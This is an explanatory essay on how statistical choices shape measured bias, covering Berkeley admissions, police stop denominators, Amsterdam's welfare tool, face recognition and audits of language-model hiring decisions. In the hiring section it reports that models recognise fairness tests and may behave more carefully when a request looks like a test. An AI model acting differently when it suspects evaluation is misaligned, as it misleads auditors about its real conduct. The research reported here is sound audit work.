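### Berkeley's admissions in 1973

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) describes the reverse case. It examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.78. It admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates.

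Each department made its own decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of 277 women. Of the 85 they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 women in all, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64. These results did not explain the overall shortfall of women.

The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most people of either sex. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2% in mechanical engineering. The pattern is visible in the six largest departments, in figures from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

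| Department | Applicants | Women among the applicants | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 4,526 | 41% | 45% | 30% |

Half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. If men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, with each department's admission rates unchanged, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

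This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into parts. It can happen only if the groups are spread unevenly over the parts and the parts differ in how often they give the favourable decision. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that nobody sued the university over the Berkeley figures, although a popular version of the story says someone did.

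### When to pool and when to split

Pooling the data hid gaps at pymetrics and created one at Berkeley, but splitting the data as finely as possible can also hide bias. Suppose a shop chain steers women who apply for management training into cashier vacancies, then hires the same share of the men and women considered for each vacancy. An audit of each vacancy separately would find no gap, but pooled figures on who becomes a manager would show one.

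The choice of reference population depends on whose conduct is in question, and on whether those people may legitimately take into account the factor that divides the groups. Berkeley's admissions committees did not choose which department an applicant applied to, so the committees should be judged by comparing applicants to the same department. The shop chain sorted people into vacancies itself, so comparing only people considered for the same vacancy removes the behaviour an auditor should be looking for. At pymetrics, each position was a separate vacancy, usually with a model fitted to that employer's staff, so generous recommendations for a warehouse job do not make up for an unfair rejection by a bank.

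The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point in causal terms. If an applicant's sex influences which department she applies to, sex affects admission partly through the department. Holding the department fixed excludes that effect from the estimate. This is appropriate for testing whether committees discriminated, which concerns only the path from sex to the committee's decision, but not for estimating the total effect of sex.

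The same data can therefore support correct answers to two different questions. Bickel and colleagues cleared the committees "on the whole", but they also argued that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields with less money and worse job prospects. Many of the less crowded departments required mathematics, which fewer women had been prepared for. The pooled gap would be more useful to a university that wanted to know whether women had an equal chance of a graduate education, or to someone who suspected the university of giving departments more places because men applied to them.

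Even the conclusion about the committees depends on the assumption, which the researchers state, that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified. If only exceptional women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias against them.

There is also a way to report one figure for a whole institution without pooling the people. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had treated the sexes alike, and then added up the differences:

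$$\sum_i \left(O_i - w_i p_i\right)$$

Here O is the number of women a department admitted, w the number who applied, and p its admission rate for all applicants. At these rates, the departments would have admitted about 1,433 women. They admitted 1,493, a small but statistically significant advantage for women. The sum of the differences can mislead, since one department that unfairly turns away 50 women and another that unfairly turns away 50 men would together give zero. An auditor should publish the sum together with each department's result.

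### Police stops and the choice of denominator

Splitting changes which people an analyst compares with each other. The denominator, the number below the line in a rate, changes who counts at all. Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, discusses an imaginary city with 100,000 black and 100,000 white residents. The police stop 10,000 black people and 5,000 white people. Whether that looks biased depends on what one divides by:

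| Stops compared with | Black people | White people | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 ÷ 100,000 | 5,000 ÷ 100,000 | 2 |
| People who commit crimes | 10,000 ÷ 15,000 | 5,000 ÷ 10,000 | 1.33 |
| People in public places | 10,000 ÷ 40,000 | 5,000 ÷ 20,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the police stop a quarter of everyone they come across, regardless of race. For traffic stops, the corresponding denominator is drivers on the road, weighted by how much they drive. Residents are a poor substitute in a town beside a motorway, where many of the people stopped live elsewhere.

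The denominator that makes the gap disappear isn't necessarily the right one. If more black people spend time in public places because of past housing discrimination, concentrating stops there perpetuates that injustice. It could itself be discriminatory if the police chose those places because of who uses them. Weinberger argues that the statistics cannot settle this, because very different causal explanations can fit the same numbers. A rate is evidence of discrimination only when combined with an assumption about how people came to be where the police found them.

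This problem arises in American courts when a defendant alleges biased policing. To get access to police records, the defendant must first show that the police treated similar people of another race differently. But nobody outside the police knows which similarities officers considered. Some lawyers propose accepting a comparison with the general population at this early stage. Weinberger would instead let the defence propose a causal account and let the prosecution respond with its own.

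Many studies include only people the police have stopped, because only they appear in the records. The North Carolina search rates described earlier have this denominator. It can reverse the apparent direction of bias. In the imaginary city, suppose 4,000 people of each race behave suspiciously and the police stop all of them. The police also stop 6,000 black people and 1,000 white people for no good reason. They then search 2,000 of the suspicious people of each race and nobody else. The search rate is 20% for black people stopped and 40% for white people stopped, so the police appear to be harder on white people, but only because the needless stops added more black people to the denominator.

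### The public, applicants and qualified applicants

Employers' figures have the same ambiguity. In this invented example, a company hires 100 people from group A and 40 from group B:

| Hires compared with | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults living nearby | 100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2% | 40 ÷ 50,000 = 0.08% | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 40 ÷ 250 = 16% | 1.6 |
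| Qualified applicants | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | 1 |

Depending on the reference population, the company seems to disadvantage B, A or nobody. A comparison with applicants suits a test of a screening tool, since the tool can act only on people who apply. But it leaves out people who never saw the advertisement or who didn't apply because of the company's reputation. A comparison with everyone in the area who could do the job would be better for including them, but someone has to estimate how many such people there are.

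A comparison with qualified applicants is the fairest if "qualified" means able to do the work. If it means meeting the employer's requirements, a needless one, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, removes the people it harms from the denominator. An extra step in the application can do the same. The pymetrics figures cover only applications that received a score, so anyone who gave up on the games before then is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

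### Combinations of groups

A tool can select people at equal rates across races and across sexes while still selecting some combinations of race and sex less often than others. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 black men, 40 black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. The selection rate is 50% for black applicants, white applicants, men and women, yet black women are only two-thirds as likely to be selected as black men or white women.

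The pymetrics data include such combinations. An audit by sex alone would have found adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in only one. Black women faced adverse impact in 56 positions, which received 44% of their applications, and black men faced it in 71 positions, which received 35% of theirs. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities follow race and are similar for both sexes.

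Both percentages are well above the 26% for black applicants as a whole because the comparison group has changed, although the recommendations are the same. The rule compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, and the highest rate among many combinations of race and sex is usually higher than the highest rate among races. A small group can also have the highest rate by chance, which adds to this effect. Reporting more and smaller groups therefore tends to lower the ratios, even if the tool hasn't changed.

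Small numbers also limit how finely anyone can look. If two groups of n people each have a true selection rate of about 50%, a gap has to exceed roughly the following size to be significant:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

An employer with 1,000 applicants can compare 500 men with 500 women and detect a gap of about 6 percentage points. Dividing the applicants by sex, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status gives 80 groups of about 12 people, and a gap between two of these groups would have to be about 40 points to be detected. The analyst would also need a stricter standard for each comparison, because 80 groups form 3,160 pairs.

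Bickel and colleagues called the evidence from small departments "really worthless", so they combined five years of data for each department. They then found that one department had admitted 16 fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 29%. Combining years gives larger numbers but hides any change over time. Berkeley admitted between 4 fewer and 25 more women than expected in each year from 1969 to 1972, then 60 more than expected in 1973.

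A sensible compromise is to choose in advance the combinations that give reason for concern, and to report how large a gap could have gone undetected in the data.

### Why a result may not hold elsewhere

An audit's results depend on the people in its data, so the same tool can show different gaps between groups in another city even if it treats every kind of person as before. For example, a tool might wrongly flag 10% of people with steady jobs and 30% of people with irregular ones, whatever their group. In a city where half of each group has irregular work, it wrongly flags 20% of both groups. In a city where 20% of group A and 80% of group B have irregular work, it wrongly flags 14% of A and 26% of B.

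An auditor who knew the mix of jobs in the second city could predict this change. A change in what the recorded facts mean is harder to predict. A gap in employment history may be a warning sign in a boom but ordinary after a wave of layoffs. If such a change affects one group more than another, no reweighting of the old data will show how the tool will treat them.

### Amsterdam's welfare tool

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair tool for checking welfare applications shows that a result from one population can fail to hold in another, even within one city. The tool, called Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, scored applications on 15 facts, none of which directly stated sex or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and to find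 something wrong in a higher share of them.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own records. The original tool gave these results:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
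| Wrongly flagged, out of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As in the COMPAS dispute, which group the tool appears to treat worse depends on which total is used as the denominator. The tool looks worse for non-Dutch citizens in two of the last three rows and worse for Dutch citizens in the other. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

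It did so by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. This weakened the link the tool could learn between signs of a non-Western background and wrongdoing.

| What made the selection | Who was more likely to be wrongly selected |
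|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the tool | Women; apparently also Dutch citizens |
| Original tool, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as likely |
| Reweighted tool, on past applications | Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal |
| Reweighted tool, in live use from June to August 2023 | Women, by 22%; Dutch citizens |

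The correction worked on the old data, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and the gap between full-time parents and other people. In live use, most of the gaps ran in the opposite direction from those in the original tool. The city also had more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations had been. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

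Part of the failure clearly came from a mismatch between the training data and the people the tool was used on. More than half of the cases in the training data were recorded as deserving investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. A tool trained on the first population and used on a population closer to the second will flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

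The reversal is harder to explain. The city had tuned the weights to the links between nationality and the 15 facts in its old investigations, and those links may have been different among new applicants. The reversal may also have been due to chance. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the city would need about 1,600 people of each sex to distinguish that gap from chance. Three months of applications in one city may not include that many. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Whichever explanation is right, the test on past applications had made the city too confident.

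### New hospitals

Medical researchers routinely test a tool at hospitals that played no part in its development, but passing one such test may show mainly that the hospital resembled the one where the tool was developed. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that predicted risks became less accurate as the new patients and their outcomes differed more from the original ones.

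A model's poor performance at a new site can also be ambiguous. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model that did worse at several new hospitals. When the researchers compared only patients who resembled those in the original data, the drop shrank or disappeared at three hospitals, so the mix of patients seemed to explain much of it. A clear drop remained at another hospital, which suggests that the model itself was less reliable than its first test indicated.

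*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a 2025 study, tested an existing model for predicting prolonged opioid use on a new population, patients of the Veterans Health Administration, which serves US military veterans. Retraining made the model better at ranking patients by risk, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with severe additional illnesses and those who had already taken opioids. The model did more good than harm overall, but its benefit was spread unevenly.

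The researchers warn that their estimate of bias depends on the veterans they tested, who may not represent patients elsewhere. They examined how often the outcome occurred in the new population, but not how the patients' other characteristics had changed. So it is unclear how much of the disparity comes from the model and how much from the mix of patients. Matching similar patients could help separate the two.

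## How the task changes the result

A tool's measured bias also depends on the task it is given, even when the people it assesses stay the same. The question, the form of the answer, the information supplied and the threshold can each change the result. Language models make this easy to study because researchers can test one model on the same résumé in several ways.

### Forced choices

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a closing section on activities and interests. This section either suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, more openly in some versions than in others, or gave no sign of background. All 620 listed English as the only language.

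When nine language models had to choose between a minority candidate and an Anglo one, the ratio of the selection rates was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths cut-off. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. When asked to name the candidate's background, the models were correct about 76% of the time, so they had not simply missed the hints.

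A forced choice records who won but not by how much. If every comparison has one winner, a ratio of 0.39 means that the Anglo candidate wins 72% of the time. In this invented example, a model sees 100 pairs, each in both orders:

| | Anglo candidate chosen | Other candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 56 pairs in which the model picks whoever comes first | 56 | 56 |
| 44 pairs in which it picks the Anglo candidate both times | 88 | 0 |
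| All 200 answers | 144 (72%) | 56 (28%) |

In the first row, the model has no preference and chooses by the order of the candidates. In the second, it might rate the Anglo candidate only a hundredth of a point higher, but each answer still counts as a full win. When Chen and Xiao had the models score each résumé out of 100 instead, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points.

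The models in the study overwhelmingly chose the candidate they saw first, as did most of the 22 models tested in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025). Showing each pair in both orders cancels this effect. If one group always came second, a model that picks the first candidate 90% of the time would produce a ratio of 0.11 for that group.

The result also depends on which résumés are compared. Chen and Xiao also paired each résumé with a copy that had no closing section. Résumés from the five backgrounds won between 58.8% and 63.4% of these comparisons, so the lowest rate was 0.93 times the highest, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Résumés whose closing section had no ethnic hints won most often, at 64.8%. The models apparently just preferred fuller résumés.

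An auditor can expose these effects by reversing the order of the candidates, allowing ties, and adding pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. If the gap between candidates with different hobbies is as large as the gap between candidates of different ethnicities, the second gap is weak evidence of ethnic bias.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and they are right if it is read as a measure of how strong a prejudice is. But an employer with one interview slot also has to choose between equally rated candidates, and a tool that always broke ties in favour of Anglo candidates would do real harm. The test should therefore allow ties only if the employer's own system does.

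When asked for yes-or-no answers, most of the nine models shortlisted every candidate, which left no gap between groups to measure. Roy and colleagues compared six forms of answer and found that numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did.

### Ties, order and recognisable tests

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested a claim that the form of the answer can reverse the direction of bias. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent five recent models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four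 at a time with ties allowed.

The reversal did not appear. The researchers made 36 planned comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study.

A test may show no difference because it isn't sensitive enough to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.1 from zero. After adding more hiring data, they could rule out a penalty for black applicants of more than about 0.05 positions. In lending and triage, they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

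Being listed first raised rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The margins of error are too wide to show that listing order matters more.

When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models treat race with special care. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. To get informative rankings, the researchers also had to vary the applications' quality, while ensuring that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then identified the request as a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

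The answer format distorted even this check. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of requests that compared no demographic groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran never forced a choice between equal candidates, so their study doesn't contradict Chen and Xiao's. They suggest that the forced ranking in the aid study may explain part of the original reversal.

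### Whom to hire and what to pay

Changing the question can reverse the bias measured on the same résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. Some models offered women about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men.

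*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found a similar pay gap when models advised candidates on what salary to ask for. In 80,000 requests that differed only in the name, all four models suggested higher targets for men, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. They also gave men a wider negotiating range.

The results may differ because a question about hiring resembles a familiar test of discrimination, while a question about salary prompts a model to repeat what men and women actually earn. Neither result shows this directly. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women.

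### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The kind of job can also reverse a gap. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, had six language models each write 60 résumés for each of 98 American occupations, or 35,280 in total. It varied the applicant's sex, then had models score the résumés and recommend pay.

Averaged over all occupations, women's and men's scores were almost equal. But in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount.

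These opposite gaps cancel in an average, as opposite gaps at different employers can when an auditor pools them. The sign of the average depends on which jobs the researcher includes. If 80% of the jobs in a test came from the female-dominated group and 20% from the male-dominated one, women would appear to have an advantage of 1.6%. If the proportions were reversed, men would appear to have the advantage.

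A gap of 2.7% can affect who gets through a selection process. In a simulated first round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass. Many candidates score close to a cut-off, so a small penalty can push some of them below it. If scores follow a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation would produce a 4.8-point gap.

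The study separated two sources of the gap. Models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed the stated sex. The models had also written different résumés for women, with more emphasis on friendliness and helping colleagues. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program identified the sex the model had been writing for from the wording in 81% of cases. A correspondence test holds the résumé fixed, so it can detect only the first source.

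Telling the models to be neutral made little difference. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, and recommends auditing each occupation separately.

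That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The models Rozado tested favoured women across 70 professions, which opposite gaps cannot produce. Rozado asked for a choice between two candidates, while the PNAS study used scores, and this may partly explain the different results. How the applicant's sex is indicated may also matter. When the PNAS researchers used names instead of stating the applicant's sex, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite.

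Some of the analysis may also have been unplanned. The public part of the study's registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists sex differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It does not include a comparison by women's share of the occupation, though part of the plan is private. A smaller study in Mexico (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) also found gender and age effects that were specific to the occupation.

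### Human employers and the work itself

Discrimination by human employers also varies from job to job. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues analysed 36,880 fictitious applications from new graduates, which they had sent to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, callback rates for black men, black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18% to 28% below those for white men with equivalent qualifications. The gap between black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management but only 1.7 points in office and administrative work.

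Gaps were largest in jobs that require analysis and dealing with people and involve little routine. Braun and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

$$\text{callback gap} \approx K \times E$$

E is the share of the evaluation that rests on subjective judgment instead of verifiable facts such as test results or licences. K reflects how much less accurately employers judge minority applicants when they rely on impressions. If E is close to zero, any gap must be small.

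Comparing managers with clerks cannot prove this because the jobs differ in many other ways, so the researchers assigned extra credentials at random. In jobs with little room for judgment, an internship in sales narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. The original gap was about 2 points, so either credential was enough to close it, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs with more room for judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

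This pattern differs from the one in the PNAS study, where the gap followed the share of women in each occupation, but the two can coexist. Braun and colleagues cite experiments in Australia and Sweden in which employers favoured women for jobs that women mostly do. An audit of a person or a model in one kind of job is therefore weak evidence about bias in another.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

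Many standard tests of language models are further from real use than any of these experiments. A typical test gives a model a short sentence about a nurse or an engineer and checks whether it continues with "he" or "she". Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but few people use a model for this kind of task.

In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Kristian Lum and colleagues called these "trick tests" and compared them with longer tasks that people might request. They asked models to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. They used the same kinds of measure on the short tests and the long ones to see how each model linked occupations with men and women.

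Across seven models, bias on the short tests did not correlate significantly with bias on the realistic ones. The short tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in realistic use.

With only seven models, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the short tests could have had moderate predictive value that the study didn't detect. The models are also several generations old. The study is a good reason not to assume that a short test predicts real behaviour, but it can't show that short tests never do.

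The two might differ for several reasons. A long answer gives a model many more choices, and a bias in one need not appear in the others. Models may also behave more carefully when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research by Gao and Kreiss that found this. They also cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more kindly when a group was mentioned explicitly than when dialect conveyed the same information.

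The models' settings can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. When they switched it on for two models, the advantage for black applicants in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm the change. Requiring the models to submit decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, did not change the results.

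### When identical treatment is the mistake

Most of these tests count any difference between groups as a sign of bias, even when the correct answer differs between the groups. The World Health Organization's usual cut-off for anaemia is a haemoglobin level of 130 grams per litre for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A medical tool that gave the same answer to a man and a woman at 125 would be wrong about one of them, but it would pass a test that changed only the patient's sex.

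Angelina Wang and colleagues built a set of tests around this problem in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), with 16,000 questions covering eight situations. Some questions concern facts, such as the American rule that men but not women must register for a possible military draft. Others concern values, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. Wang and colleagues separate the two because a model can get factual questions wrong through ignorance, while people may reasonably dispute the answers to questions about values.

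A useful test must include both questions where the groups should be treated alike and questions where they should be treated differently. Suppose there are 100 of each, and a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 60 of the questions that call for it and wrongly distinguishes them in 20 of the others. It has found 60% of the relevant differences, and 75% of the distinctions it draws are appropriate (60 out of 80). A model that never distinguished between groups would get all 100 of the equal-treatment questions right and the other 100 wrong.

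Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that those that did well on existing fairness tests did not always do well on the new ones. Some methods of reducing bias made the models worse at recognising relevant differences. Someone still has to decide which differences are relevant, and this is often disputed in hiring or lending.

### Face recognition: one face or many

Measurements of face recognition show how the task changes the result. The software scores how similar two photographs are and counts a score above a threshold as a match. One-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, compares a face with a single stored photograph, while one-to-many matching, such as a police search, compares it with a whole database.

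A larger database gives the software more chances to make a mistake. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photographs is:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Suppose f is one in a million for group A and one in 100,000 for group B:

| Photographs searched | False match in A | False match in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
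| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The software is ten times as likely to be wrong about someone in group B in a single comparison, but few people unlocking a phone would notice. In a search of 10,000 photographs, the gap becomes a serious problem. In a search of a million, the ratio between the groups' error rates shrinks to 1.6 because the search is unreliable for everyone. Real comparisons are not independent, and people tend to be mistaken for others of the same sex, race and age, so the mix of photographs in the database matters as well as their number.

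In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many one-to-one face recognition algorithms falsely matched photos of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of white people. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no such gap, so a large gap is not inevitable.

The most striking recent figures come from Britain. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police used to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. For people who were not in the database being searched, the laboratory measured how often the software nevertheless returned a match. At a low threshold, the rates were:

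| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for black people as a whole was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and black women accounted for most of it. An audit by race alone would have made the software look far worse for black men than it was.

A higher threshold greatly reduced the gap, but it also reduced the number of leads. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the missing matches would have been wrong, so that fall does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm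 whose tests showed no statistically significant bias.

Police also use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. In a 2023 test of the system used in London and South Wales, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between racial groups at a threshold of 0.6, but more false matches for black people at lower thresholds. At 0.6, the system produced a false alert for about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.
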